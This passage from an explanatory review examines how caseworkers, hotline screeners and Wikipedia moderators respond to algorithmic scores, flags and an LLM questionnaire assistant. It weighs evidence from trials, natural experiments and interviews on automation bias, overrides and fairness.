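The researchers built the assistant with Colorado's labour department after watching its adjudicators copy questions from personal lists and adapt them to each claim. One language model read the claim and suggested topics to ask about. The adjudicator chose some of these or typed an instruction, and a second model drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Both models were small versions of Llama 3, an open model that could run inside the department's secure system, and were much less capable than the best models now available.

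Eight adjudicators, who used the assistant in alternate weeks, worked on a sample of 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without, and they produced 788 draft questionnaires. Six members of the department's quality-assurance and senior management staff then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing how either had been written. Some pairs included the questionnaire the department had originally sent or one that the models had written alone.

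| Pair of questionnaires | Number of comparisons | Which one reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the assistant or without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Models alone or the original | 90 | Models 54%, original 31% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator without the assistant or the original | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with the assistant or models alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the assistant (p < 0.001) |

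The assistant did not save time either. Adjudicators took an average of four seconds less per questionnaire with it, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). They finished some simple claims faster, but on complicated ones, editing the draft took up the time it had saved. They asked slightly more questions with the assistant, 4.3 per questionnaire instead of 3.8. They followed up on 87% of claims both with and without it, so it did not lead them to send questions when they already had enough information, which Magesh and colleagues had worried would happen if questions became easy to produce.

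All eight users still called it very or somewhat useful, even though it brought no measurable improvement on average. Six said they would use it regularly, and half thought it saved them time. Similarly, the fraud analysts felt surer of their decisions when they saw explanations, although the explanations brought no measurable improvement on average either.

### Why the comparison with past records was misleading

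An agency that tried this assistant without a control group would have had good reason to buy it. Staff were pleased, and reviewers tended to prefer the models' questionnaires to the department's earlier ones. Magesh and colleagues call this a significant improvement, although the p-value was 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

But adjudicators in the trial also did better than the past questionnaires when they had no assistant. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, since managers helped choose them. They had no backlog of real claims to clear during the trial, and their screen put all the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

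If an agency introduces a fraud score along with new training, a cleaner screen and a smaller caseload, its reviewers may improve for reasons unrelated to the score. A simple before-and-after comparison would then make the score look effective. A comparison group that received everything except the score would reveal this.

The control group also has a weakness, because it only shows how the assistant performs in good working conditions. An overworked new employee during a recession might gain more from the assistant than an experienced one with plenty of time. Magesh and colleagues think this is likely, but their trial cannot confirm it.

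### Editing and reliance

The adjudicators sent the models' draft questionnaire unchanged in 22% of cases, replaced it almost entirely in 1%, and edited it in the rest. Reviewers strongly preferred the final questionnaires to the models' drafts, so the edits generally helped. Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of automation bias or algorithm aversion.

This is reassuring about how people treat a draft, but it is a weak test of automation bias. Leaving a good draft alone is sensible, and the researchers did not check whether the unchanged drafts contained mistakes that an adjudicator should have noticed. An adjudicator can also edit part of a draft, keeping three questions and rewriting the fourth, while a reviewer usually has to confirm or reject a fraud flag.

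Reviewers also preferred adjudicators working alone to the models working alone. Adding the models did not improve the adjudicators' questionnaires on average, although Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review suggests that combining the two should help when people do better alone than the models do.

Two of the eight adjudicators may have been exceptions. They said the assistant often helped them find topics they would have missed, and they asked an average of 1.1 more questions when they used it. Reviewers rated their questionnaires well below their colleagues' when they worked without the assistant, but this gap disappeared when they used it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the assistant could make decisions depend less on which adjudicator a claimant gets, especially if new staff benefit most.

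That would matter in benefits work, where claimants can't choose their adjudicator. But the researchers grouped people by their answers to a survey after the trial, not by their experience, and all 96 comparisons behind the improvement involved the work of the same two people. The trial also used old claims, so no claimant or employer answered the new questions, and no adjudicator used the answers to make a decision. Better questions might lead to fewer wrongful refusals, but testing that would require a trial on live claims.

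## Natural experiments in live systems

Few agencies randomise a risk score as the Colorado counties did. Allegheny County, for example, gave its score to all hotline staff at once, which left no comparison group. Researchers then have to look for what economists call a natural experiment, in which similar cases happened to reach reviewers with different machine output. A software fault may display the wrong score for some families, a threshold may flag one post but not a nearly identical one, or a technical limit may hide the score at certain times of day. If the cases are otherwise alike, the difference in output explains any difference in how reviewers treat them.

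Natural experiments are useful because they study reviewers doing their ordinary work on real cases, but those cases are not randomly assigned. A fault in the system may mostly affect families with long records, and reports that reach a team in the morning may differ from those that reach it in the afternoon. Comparing cases that score just above and just below a threshold is usually fairer, because they should closely resemble each other, but the result applies only to cases near the threshold.

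### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Workers on Allegheny County's child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. In the first version of the tool, one model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the system flagged the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but workers could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

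For more than a year, a fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zero for nonzero values, so the models used incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones to see whether workers had followed the wrong scores.

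Workers took the tool into account. They investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the flag, compared with 58% of equivalent cases before the tool arrived. But they investigated only 66% of the cases that the system flagged, so they overrode the flag about a third of the time, even though this required a supervisor's approval. When the flag was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time.

The pattern was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the fault had cut a qualifying family's removal score by more than 12 points, workers investigated about as often as when the flag appeared.

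They could do this because the fault affected only the copy of the data that went into the score. Workers could still open the county's records and see the family's true history, and they had heard what the caller said. The reviewer in the earlier fraud example sees only the mismatch that the software detected. The Allegheny case is therefore good evidence that people can correct a data error when they have the right data, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a model has made a poor prediction from correct data.

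De-Arteaga and colleagues add that many of the workers had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw records. Staff who have always had a score might be less practised at reading them. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. Listing the details behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

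### Why the glitch was not a random test

Two years later, the same researchers reanalysed the glitch in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova). They trained models to predict the size of the error from other details of the case, and these did much better than guessing, which showed that the errors were not random. This makes sense, because a query that wrongly returns zero causes no error when the true number is zero, so the fault could mainly affect families with something on record.

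Fogliato and colleagues found that, among families with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. A low score can hardly have made workers more likely to investigate, so these families must have looked more worrying in other ways. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were also about 2.8 times as high for them, which supports this explanation.

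The researchers conclude that workers avoided missing these cases. The comparison rules out blind obedience, but it could fail to show that a wrong score influenced workers. Suppose workers would have investigated 75% of these families if the screen had shown the right score, and the low score reduced this to 65%. If they investigated 55% of other families with the same correct score, the researchers would compare 65% with 55%. The workers would appear not to have been misled, although the error had prevented the investigation of one in ten of these families.

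Wrong flags are even harder to study because Fogliato and colleagues had only 41 cases in which the system displayed a flag that it should not have. If the earlier figure of 57% came from about that many cases, its margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 72%. In that case, chance alone could explain why workers investigated wrongly flagged cases less often than flagged cases in general.

The second paper also compares wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged ones. Workers investigated the wrongly flagged cases more often (p = 0.02, which misses the researchers' strict 1% threshold), and those investigations led to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias. This is consistent with the earlier paper, because workers may have caught some wrong flags but followed others in cases they would have rejected without a flag. An agency needs the comparison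 with unflagged cases to detect this influence, since it can be present even when workers override wrong flags at a higher rate.

The override rate depends on how researchers measure it. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that supervisors overrode the mandatory flag for 21% of children, compared with 34% of cases in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues counted children instead of reports, used corrected scores and followed the county for about five months longer.

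### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Both teams also estimated what the tool would have done alone. Fogliato and colleagues assigned the same number of investigations to the reports with the highest displayed scores. Cheng and colleagues assumed an investigation for every child with a corrected score of 15 or more. The table gives the share that workers investigated and the share that the tool would have selected.

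| Study and group | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues: reports with a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Cheng and colleagues: Black children | 52.5% | 61.8% | 71% |
| Cheng and colleagues: white children | 41.2% | 52.8% | 51% |

In both studies, the gap between groups was much smaller with the workers than it would have been with the tool alone. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a gap of 9 points with the workers and 15 with the tool alone, while Cheng and colleagues estimated 9 and 20. The first comparison is fairer because it holds the number of investigations constant, whereas Cheng and colleagues' rule would have led to more children being investigated than under the workers. Their threshold of 15 also produced one of the largest gaps of any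 they tried, although the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold from 10 to 20.

Fogliato and colleagues found a similar result for poverty. Workers would have investigated 65% of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of the rest if they had relied on the tool alone. They investigated 58% and 57%, respectively, when they used it as an aid.

Workers achieved this by overriding the rule in different directions for Black and white children. In Cheng and colleagues' data, they disagreed with it for about 35% of Black children and 37% of white children. Of all the Black children, workers declined to investigate 22.3% whom the rule would have selected and added 13.1% whom it would have passed over. For white children, they declined 17.6% and added about 19.5% (the last figure comes from the paper's totals). The override rate alone would therefore have shown almost no difference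 between the groups.

Fogliato and colleagues' regressions gave a similar result. Workers responded to a higher score about equally whether or not a Black child was involved, so the researchers found no sign of selective adherence. They attribute the smaller gap to information workers used besides the score. Interviews with the workers give some idea of what it was.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since one group of children might be in greater danger. On the outcomes Cheng and colleagues could measure, the tool alone would have been right more often than the workers, 51.0% of the time versus 46.5%. They counted an investigation as correct if the authorities removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But an investigation makes removal more likely, so the decision affects the evidence used to judge it. Workers also told the researchers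 that they were looking for immediate danger, such as a home with no food, and not trying to predict either outcome. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether the workers were worse at protecting children.

Researchers disagree more about whether introducing the tool changed the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap fell from 11.3 points to 9 but warned that other policy changes could explain the drop. They also cite an official evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which found smaller racial gaps in investigation rates but possibly larger ones in accuracy. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), Haim and Vaithianathan summarise a 2023 study in which Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan credited the tool with reducing gaps in investigations,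 case openings and removals.

The before-and-after figures in the table need caution because investigation rates fell for both groups in Fogliato and colleagues' data but rose for both in Cheng and colleagues'. The teams counted different units and excluded different cases. If those choices can reverse the trend in investigations, they could easily produce or remove a two-point change in the gap. The finding that workers narrowed the tool's own gap is more reliable because it appears in both datasets and at many thresholds.

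### A score that teams could see only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States, again in child protection. In each session, a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers have an hour to discuss up to four reports. From December 2021, the supervisor could open a dashboard with a score from 1 to 20, a risk category and a colour from green to red. Because of a limitation in the county's case management system, the score was available in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Staff signed up for sessions as their schedules allowed, so the morning and afternoon teams came from the same workforce.

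The researchers report small effects. The score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families, and to give some of those they did investigate an informal assessment instead of a formal inquiry. It changed little for high-risk families, and the effects faded with time. In the analysis with the most controls, teams that used the score investigated about nine percentage points fewer low-risk and medium-risk reports, compared with two to four points fewer in the other categories. The difference between these two groups and the very-low-risk reports is significant only at the 10% level.

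The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan could only compare morning and afternoon decisions made after the tool arrived because, as they explain later in the paper, unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling the two sessions apart before then. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the tool arrived with the change in afternoon decisions. That would cancel out any permanent difference between the sessions.

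Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, so investigations were more common where the score was available. The main finding would suggest the opposite. The teams' cases also differed, with afternoon teams seeing more reports at both ends of the risk scale and more that involved parents' drug or alcohol use. Statistical controls can adjust for these differences, but not for unrecorded ones. Supervisors could also choose whether to open the score, and may have done so for cases that already seemed difficult.

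Vaithianathan works at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the Colorado tools, so she had some reason to hope for a larger effect. That makes the modest conclusion more credible, but the comparison is still flawed. Grimon and Mills's randomised trial remains much better evidence of a score's effect in this kind of meeting.

The score changed fewer decisions over time, even though records show staff opening it more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have already learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate.

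The researchers also compared reports on either side of the boundaries between colour categories. Most boundaries made no difference, but teams were more likely to investigate reports just inside the red category than those at the top of the orange one, although their predicted risk was almost the same. At the boundary between the two lowest categories, teams were unexpectedly less likely to investigate reports in the higher category. These conflicting results are weak evidence that colours influence decisions, but they are a good reason to test the effect properly.

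### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia provides a much larger test of thresholds. Volunteers watch a list of recent edits and can revert bad ones, restoring the page to an earlier version. A program called ORES estimates the probability that each edit is damaging, and an optional display called RCFilters puts coloured flags on edits that score above certain thresholds. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied the system in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Halfaker had helped to develop ORES.

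They compared edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a threshold. An edit just below a threshold is about as likely to be damaging as one just above it, but only the edit above it is flagged. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The table combines edits from both sides of each threshold.

| Flag and label | Edits near the threshold | Reverted | Reverts that a third editor undid | Edits by unregistered editors |
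|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, "maybe damaging" | 14.2 million | 13% | 3.8% | 45% |
| Orange, "likely damaging" | 2.3 million | 45% | 3.0% | 87% |
| Red, "very likely damaging" | 0.4 million | 85% | 3.7% | 94% |

At the lowest threshold, which triggers a yellow flag, moderators reverted about 17% of edits just above the line and under 6% of those just below it. The flag roughly tripled the chance of a revert, even though yellow flags were off by default and many moderators would not have seen them. Flags had less room to raise the revert rate at the higher thresholds. Moderators reverted 45% of edits near the orange line and 85% of those near the red one, counting both flagged and unflagged edits.

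TeBlunthuis and colleagues also wanted to know which editors gained or lost from the flags. Moderators often treat a missing account or profile page as a warning sign, because newcomers and anonymous editors break the rules more often. They may therefore scrutinise a newcomer's harmless edit and miss a regular's bad one. A flag could counteract this by drawing attention to the edit itself.

That is broadly what happened. Flags increased reverts most among established editors, whom moderators would otherwise have tended to trust. TeBlunthuis and colleagues caution that the effect depends on the sign of experience, so having an account and having a profile page may not work in the same way. The gain in fairness came partly from moderators reverting more edits by people they had previously left alone, not from sparing newcomers.

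This result covers how moderators treat edits near a threshold. It doesn't show whose edits tend to score near one. Unregistered editors made 45% of the edits around the yellow threshold but 94% of those around the red one, where registered editors with a profile page made about 0.2%. TeBlunthuis and colleagues acknowledge that ORES is biased against unregistered editors. A system can therefore narrow the gap in how moderators treat people with similar scores while giving one group high scores more often than its behaviour justifies.

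### Being looked at and being judged guilty

The threefold jump may partly reflect which edits moderators read, rather than automation bias. A flag can make a moderator more likely to judge an edit bad, but it can also lead the moderator to read an edit that nobody would otherwise have opened. Wikipedia's history records every revert but not which edits moderators read and left alone, so it can't show how much each effect contributed.

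Two invented explanations fit the figures equally well:

- Moderators read 30% of the edits just below the line and 85% of those just above it. They revert 20% of whatever they read, flagged or not. This gives revert rates of 6% and 17%.
- Moderators read 60% of the edits on both sides. They revert 10% of the unflagged edits they read and 28% of the flagged ones. This also gives about 6% and 17%.

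The flag may change only where moderators look, while they judge every edit by the same standard, or it may lead them to judge flagged and unflagged edits of the same quality differently. Only a difference in judgment could be automation bias, and even that might arise because the flag prompted a closer reading that revealed real damage.

The Wikipedia result may mainly show that flags affect which cases reviewers look at. Fraud staff who must decide every flagged case have to open the file anyway, so once a case arrives, a flag can raise the number of confirmations only by changing the reviewer's judgement. The Wikipedia result gives no estimate of how many wrong flags a benefits caseworker would confirm. A revert is also much easier to undo than a stopped benefit.

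TeBlunthuis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether the extra reverts were mistakes. They counted a revert as controversial if a third person, neither the original editor nor the one who reverted the edit, undid it. Flags slightly reduced the share of reverts that were controversial. If moderators had been blindly reverting good edits because of the flags, other editors would probably have objected more often.

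But this measure has the same weakness as a low appeal rate. People can undo a bad revert only if they notice it, and third parties undid only 3% to 4% of reverts near any threshold. A person checking the revert may also have seen the flag on the original edit and trusted it for the same reason the moderator did. The small fall could therefore mean that moderators made better decisions or that the flag discouraged people from objecting.

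### Swedish caseworkers who depart from an algorithm

None of these comparisons shows whether people were better off because a reviewer overrode the machine. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) comes closer, and its setting is much more like benefits work. Sweden's Public Employment Service uses an algorithm to predict how likely an unemployed person is to find work independently within six months. The algorithm recommends either searching independently or joining a programme, such as coaching, training or a language course. A caseworker then talks to the jobseeker remotely and decides. These decisions are about help, although a jobseeker who refuses a programme may face a sanction.

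The natural experiment comes from the booking system. Jobseekers choose a time slot without knowing who will take the meeting, and the agency does not systematically allocate caseworkers to slots. Some caseworkers depart from the algorithm more often than others, so similar jobseekers get different treatment by chance. The caseworkers do not provide the coaching or monitor the job search themselves, so if one caseworker's jobseekers do better, the likely reason is the treatment the caseworker assigned rather than the caseworker's personal help. Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers from 2022.

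She first asked whether caseworkers gave programme places to the jobseekers least likely to find work on their own. Nobody can observe how people in a programme would have done without it, so she looked at those who weren't given places. Suppose there are 30 places for 100 jobseekers. If the 30 with the worst prospects get them, the other 70 should find jobs at a high rate. If places go to people who would have found work anyway, some people with poor prospects remain among the 70, and fewer of the 70 find jobs.

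Rambjer estimates that this rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had strictly followed the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The average loss is small, but the comparison is with a weak algorithm. The agency put its accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification, and replaced it in April 2023 because it performed poorly. The algorithm had also been trained on faulty records. In a manual check, 20% to 25% of case files contained notes about jobs or studies that were missing from the agency's register.

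Rambjer tested whether caseworkers who departed from the recommendation were choosing the people who would benefit most, which could justify a poor match to need. Someone with moderate prospects may gain more from coaching than someone whose main obstacle is serious illness, and an algorithm that predicts only unemployment cannot make that distinction. She compared caseworkers who often departed from the recommendation with those who seldom did. More frequent departures were associated with lower employment overall, so on average they did not help jobseekers find work. The result held when she excluded people who were still in a programme at follow-up and so had less chance to take a job.

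It is less clear why the departures failed. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for coaching. Jobseekers they sent to search alone because they had good prospects did better than randomly chosen jobseekers would have. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction is unlikely to be the whole explanation and that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims. But a caseworker can predict better than chance and still worse than the algorithm, so this evidence does not rule out poor prediction. The agency also told caseworkers to consider jobseekers' preferences. Respecting someone's wish to avoid a course may be reasonable even if it slightly lowers their chance of employment.

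Allegheny's workers and Sweden's caseworkers both had information that their algorithms lacked, but Allegheny's may have been more useful. A caller's description of an injured child bears directly on whether to investigate, while a short conversation may reveal little about whether someone will have a job in six months. Swedish caseworkers also have few chances to learn from their decisions, because jobseekers have no permanent caseworker and those sent to a programme move to a local office.

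Results varied among caseworkers. Those who matched places to need better than the algorithm also achieved higher employment overall. Those who matched them less well had better results among the people they sent to programmes, which could mean that they chose people who would benefit or people who already had better prospects. Rambjer could follow employment for at most 12 months, and for the full 12 months in only about half the cases, so a training course that improved employment only after two years would appear ineffective.

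Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm's recommendations also changed who received help. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified. Caseworkers reduced this imbalance by giving places to more native-born jobseekers. Over the period Rambjer could observe, employment among the native-born fell as a result, while employment among immigrants did not change.

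## Transcripts and interviews on scores and consequences

Rambjer's employment records suggest that Swedish caseworkers had aims besides getting people into work quickly, but they don't show what those aims were. To find out, researchers have to listen to reviewers at work or interview them. Several have done so in child protection, where reviewers again decide whether to look into a family's situation, not whether to stop a benefit.

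### What teams said when they saw a score

The randomised trial in Douglas County, Colorado, could not show whether a score reduced harm to children, but it produced recordings of the teams' meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) coded transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. For some reports (the researchers do not say how many), the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

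Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. They went through the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. The county told them to open the score only after this first discussion. Reviewers in a queue of flagged cases see the flag first, and language models in the 2026 welfare simulation corrected fewer routine errors in that order. Opening the score later probably made it easier for the Douglas County teams to keep their own view.

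When the score agreed with the team's decision, workers noted this and moved on. One said that when the score supports your decision, "you're good". Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a team questioning a score that agreed with its decision.

Teams seem to have treated middling scores as uninformative. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Another team, unsure about a complicated report, looked up the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. An 8 was fairly good evidence that removal was unlikely, although it did not reflect the new allegation. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even those with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

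Teams discussed a score most when it conflicted with their decision. Workers usually attributed the conflict to a fault in the tool and kept their decision. They thought the tool gave too much weight to old records, reacted too strongly to facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked details that a person would consider. In four cases, for example, they justified closing the report on the grounds that the family was already in contact with social workers or someone had already referred the parents to a substance abuse counsellor.

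Workers were right that a fresh injury could not raise the score, because the tool did not use the new allegation. Some of their other explanations were guesses. One worker attributed a low score to the family having only a single drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Workers also liked to guess a score before opening it, and they expected families with long records to score high.

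Teams checked whether old records had inflated a high score only when they disagreed with it, although old records can also inflate scores that teams agree with. This uneven scrutiny resembles selective adherence. It probably affected teams' confidence more than their decisions, which nearly always stayed the same.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Both times, the team reconsidered evidence it already had after seeing the score. In the first case, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged colleagues to reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching, because nobody had ruled out abuse. In the second, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one worker was no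 longer comfortable closing the report, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation.

### How much such a tool can change

Eiermann and colleagues infer that these habits limit how much a tool can influence decisions, even if policy requires staff to consult it and staff accept the idea of ranking families by risk. In an invented example, a team sees scores for 100 reports. It ignores 50 scores because they are middling. Of the rest, 35 agree with the team's decisions and 15 conflict with them. If the team changes its mind in one in ten of those conflicts, the tool alters one or two decisions. A more accurate model would make little difference unless it also made the team more willing to change its mind.

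The researchers tested this by looking for an association between scores and decisions, and found none (p = 0.72). But the published estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with a ten-point higher score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half or raising them by about 80%. Even a true lack of association would not prove that the scores had no influence. Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship in their Colorado trial, even though children did better when teams could see the score.

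The transcripts are better evidence that the teams were not simply obeying the tool. They also contain no sign of open resistance, or that workers felt the tool threatened their authority. But the recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, and the teams had an established procedure that required them to agree. Eiermann and colleagues think staff might respond differently where they must decide faster, or where an understaffed agency encourages them to rely on the score.

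The workers also knew that researchers were recording them. One told a colleague, "this is why they're watching us." Eiermann and colleagues doubt that workers censored themselves, since the workers did not know what the researchers wanted to find out and chatted freely about their personal interests. But people who chat freely may still follow procedure more carefully when someone is watching. An unobserved team might open the score early to save time, or not open it at all.

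### Why hotline workers in Allegheny County disagreed with the tool

In Allegheny County, researchers could ask workers to explain their decisions as they made them. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners, who take the calls and recommend a response, and four supervisors, who make the final decision. They watched call screeners make seven recommendations with the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each. Cheng and colleagues appear to have interviewed the same 13 people, so the two papers amount to one sample.

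The table gives examples from both counties of workers who went against a score.

| County | Score | What workers took into account | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | 19 | The agency had already investigated the concerns | Close the report |
| Allegheny | 20 | The child was already in custody, so visiting the family would achieve nothing | Close the report |
| Allegheny | 11 | Alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and serious dental problems, all in one family | Investigate |
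| Allegheny | Low | A visiting relative, whom the tool had not included, might be dangerous | Investigate |
| Allegheny | Lowest category | A mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's medicine, and there had been a similar report before | Investigate |

The Allegheny workers looked for the reasons behind the facts in the file. Repeated reports about a family can raise its score, but call screeners had spoken to the callers and sometimes concluded that two parents were reporting each other during a dispute. One worker told Cheng and colleagues that someone's time in prison ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A score could be right on average for families with such a history and still be wrong about a particular family.

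These habits may partly explain how the workers narrowed the tool's racial gap. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, and too low if they had little. Black families tend to have more of this history, so workers who discounted it would override high scores for them more often. Five call screeners also said they allowed for racial bias among the people who report families. Others said they did not consider race, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome."

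However, the interviews are weak evidence of what caused the smaller gap. They took place in 2021, but the decisions were made from 2016 to 2018, when the county used an earlier version of the tool. Four of the nine call screeners had been in the job for three years or less, so they probably played no part in those decisions. The researchers also showed workers figures on the gap before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have prompted explanations that nobody had in mind when the decisions were made.

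Workers also knew little about the tool they were judging. The county published technical documents but deliberately gave staff few details, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. Some staff experimented by leaving a family member out of the calculation to see how the score changed. They also bet on scores, much as the Douglas County teams did. They often guessed correctly, but scores still surprised them, and the tool still caused tension after five years.

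Some of the staff's beliefs about the score were too simple. One call screener thought being on welfare raised a family's score. According to the county's documentation, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. A supervisor pointed out that poorer families could still score higher because of other records that often accompany welfare, such as public mental health treatment.

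### How practitioners describe their own reliance

*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews with 13 children's services practitioners at four sites in the United States and Britain. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored the tool, and only one deferred to it. Two people fitted two descriptions and are counted twice.

A practitioner counted as combining the two just by showing a willingness to reconsider a decision because of the tool. One said that a score of 20 would make them look at a case again but perhaps not change their mind. That is close to what the Douglas County teams did, so Snow's result does not mean that tools were changing nine practitioners' decisions.

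Snow also asked participants to talk through three invented cases. One participant had said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when given a case in which a child had five flags and the practitioner's own dealings with the child had raised no concerns, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that the participant was being cautious rather than trusting the tool, and notes that no participant dropped their own concerns because of a low score.

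Interviewers who ask directly can easily miss this kind of deference, because staff who say they do whatever the computer recommends are admitting to poor work. At least one agency had also told staff not to base a decision solely on the tool. The tools' designers arranged Snow's interviews, which may have discouraged some criticism or brought in people who liked the tools. At two of the four sites, practitioners were not yet using the tool in their everyday work, so they were predicting their own behaviour. Snow's finding that deference was rare is therefore weaker evidence than the transcripts, which at least record real discussions.

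Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement generally understood it better than those who ignored it, and were more willing to admit that people make mistakes. They were also more likely to have had a chance to suggest improvements. One practitioner stopped using the tool after complaining about out-of-date data and seeing no change, while another, invited to help fix the same problem, kept using it. This could mean that involving staff makes them more willing to use a tool. But someone who ignores a tool also has little reason to learn how it works, so ignoring it may have led to the poorer understanding.

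Staff may also lack the time to use a tool as they would like. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 16 of 20 child welfare staff said that constraints such as high caseloads kept them from using algorithms as intended. One assessment required them to interview foster parents, relatives and teachers to get consistent information. A worker without time for these interviews may believe in checking every result but still have to rely on what is already in the file.

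### Whether reviewers think about the person affected

Child protection staff think about consequences, but mostly about danger to the child. While screening reports, an Allegheny call screener looked for signs that a child felt unsafe or was often home alone, and said staff ask callers whether there is food in the fridge. The workers who wanted to close the report on the child in custody also considered whether an investigation would help.

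They said less about what an investigation does to parents who have done nothing wrong. None of the remarks that Eiermann and colleagues quote concerns a family's distress or fear of losing a child. The researchers were studying reactions to scores, so they may have left such remarks out. One Allegheny worker did tell Cheng and colleagues that the agency's involvement itself makes a child's removal more likely, because only the agency can remove the child.

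This limits what we can learn from the interviews about benefits and fraud work. In child protection, the worker is trying to protect the child but usually suspects an adult. In a fraud review, the reviewer suspects the claimant, who will also lose the money if the reviewer is wrong. On a platform, a suspected user can lose their account. A reviewer may care a great deal about vulnerable people and still give little thought to someone she suspects of cheating.

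A fraud reviewer's task may also discourage her from thinking about hardship, because whether claimants lied does not depend on whether they can pay their rent without the benefit. A reviewer who asks only whether the flag is correct will miss that hardship affects how sure she should be before stopping the money, since it increases the harm of a wrongful sanction in the threshold rule.

In the interviews described earlier, recruiters, bankers and card-fraud analysts rarely expressed concern for the person affected. But the researchers asked them mainly about using software, not about how a rejected applicant or a blocked customer would cope.

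### Fear of a miss

Practitioners spoke more readily about missing a child in danger. In one of Snow's invented cases, the tool rates a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance. The previous week, staff had closed an almost identical case, and that child was in fact being abused. Several participants said they would be more cautious with the boy because of the earlier mistake, and some admitted worry would influence them.

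Snow calls this recall bias, the tendency to give too much weight to an example that comes easily to mind, but she accepts that some of it could be reasonable learning. Whether it is bias or learning depends on how many other outcomes the worker knows. Suppose a worker knows the outcomes of 200 similar cases she closed, and in four of them the child turned out to be in danger. Another mistake raises the rate from 2% to about 2.5%, which is little reason to change her practice. If she knows the outcomes of only ten cases, all of which ended well, one mistake raises the rate from zero to one in eleven, so her strong reaction might be a sensible response to very little information.

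Hotline workers get some feedback when someone reports a family again. One Allegheny call screener described a new report, with another high score, about parents the agency had just investigated and found to be caring properly for their children. But if nobody reports the family again, the worker who closed the case may never know whether the child was safe or was harmed without anyone noticing. Card-fraud analysts, by contrast, regularly hear about their mistakes.

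### Does software make officials feel less responsible?

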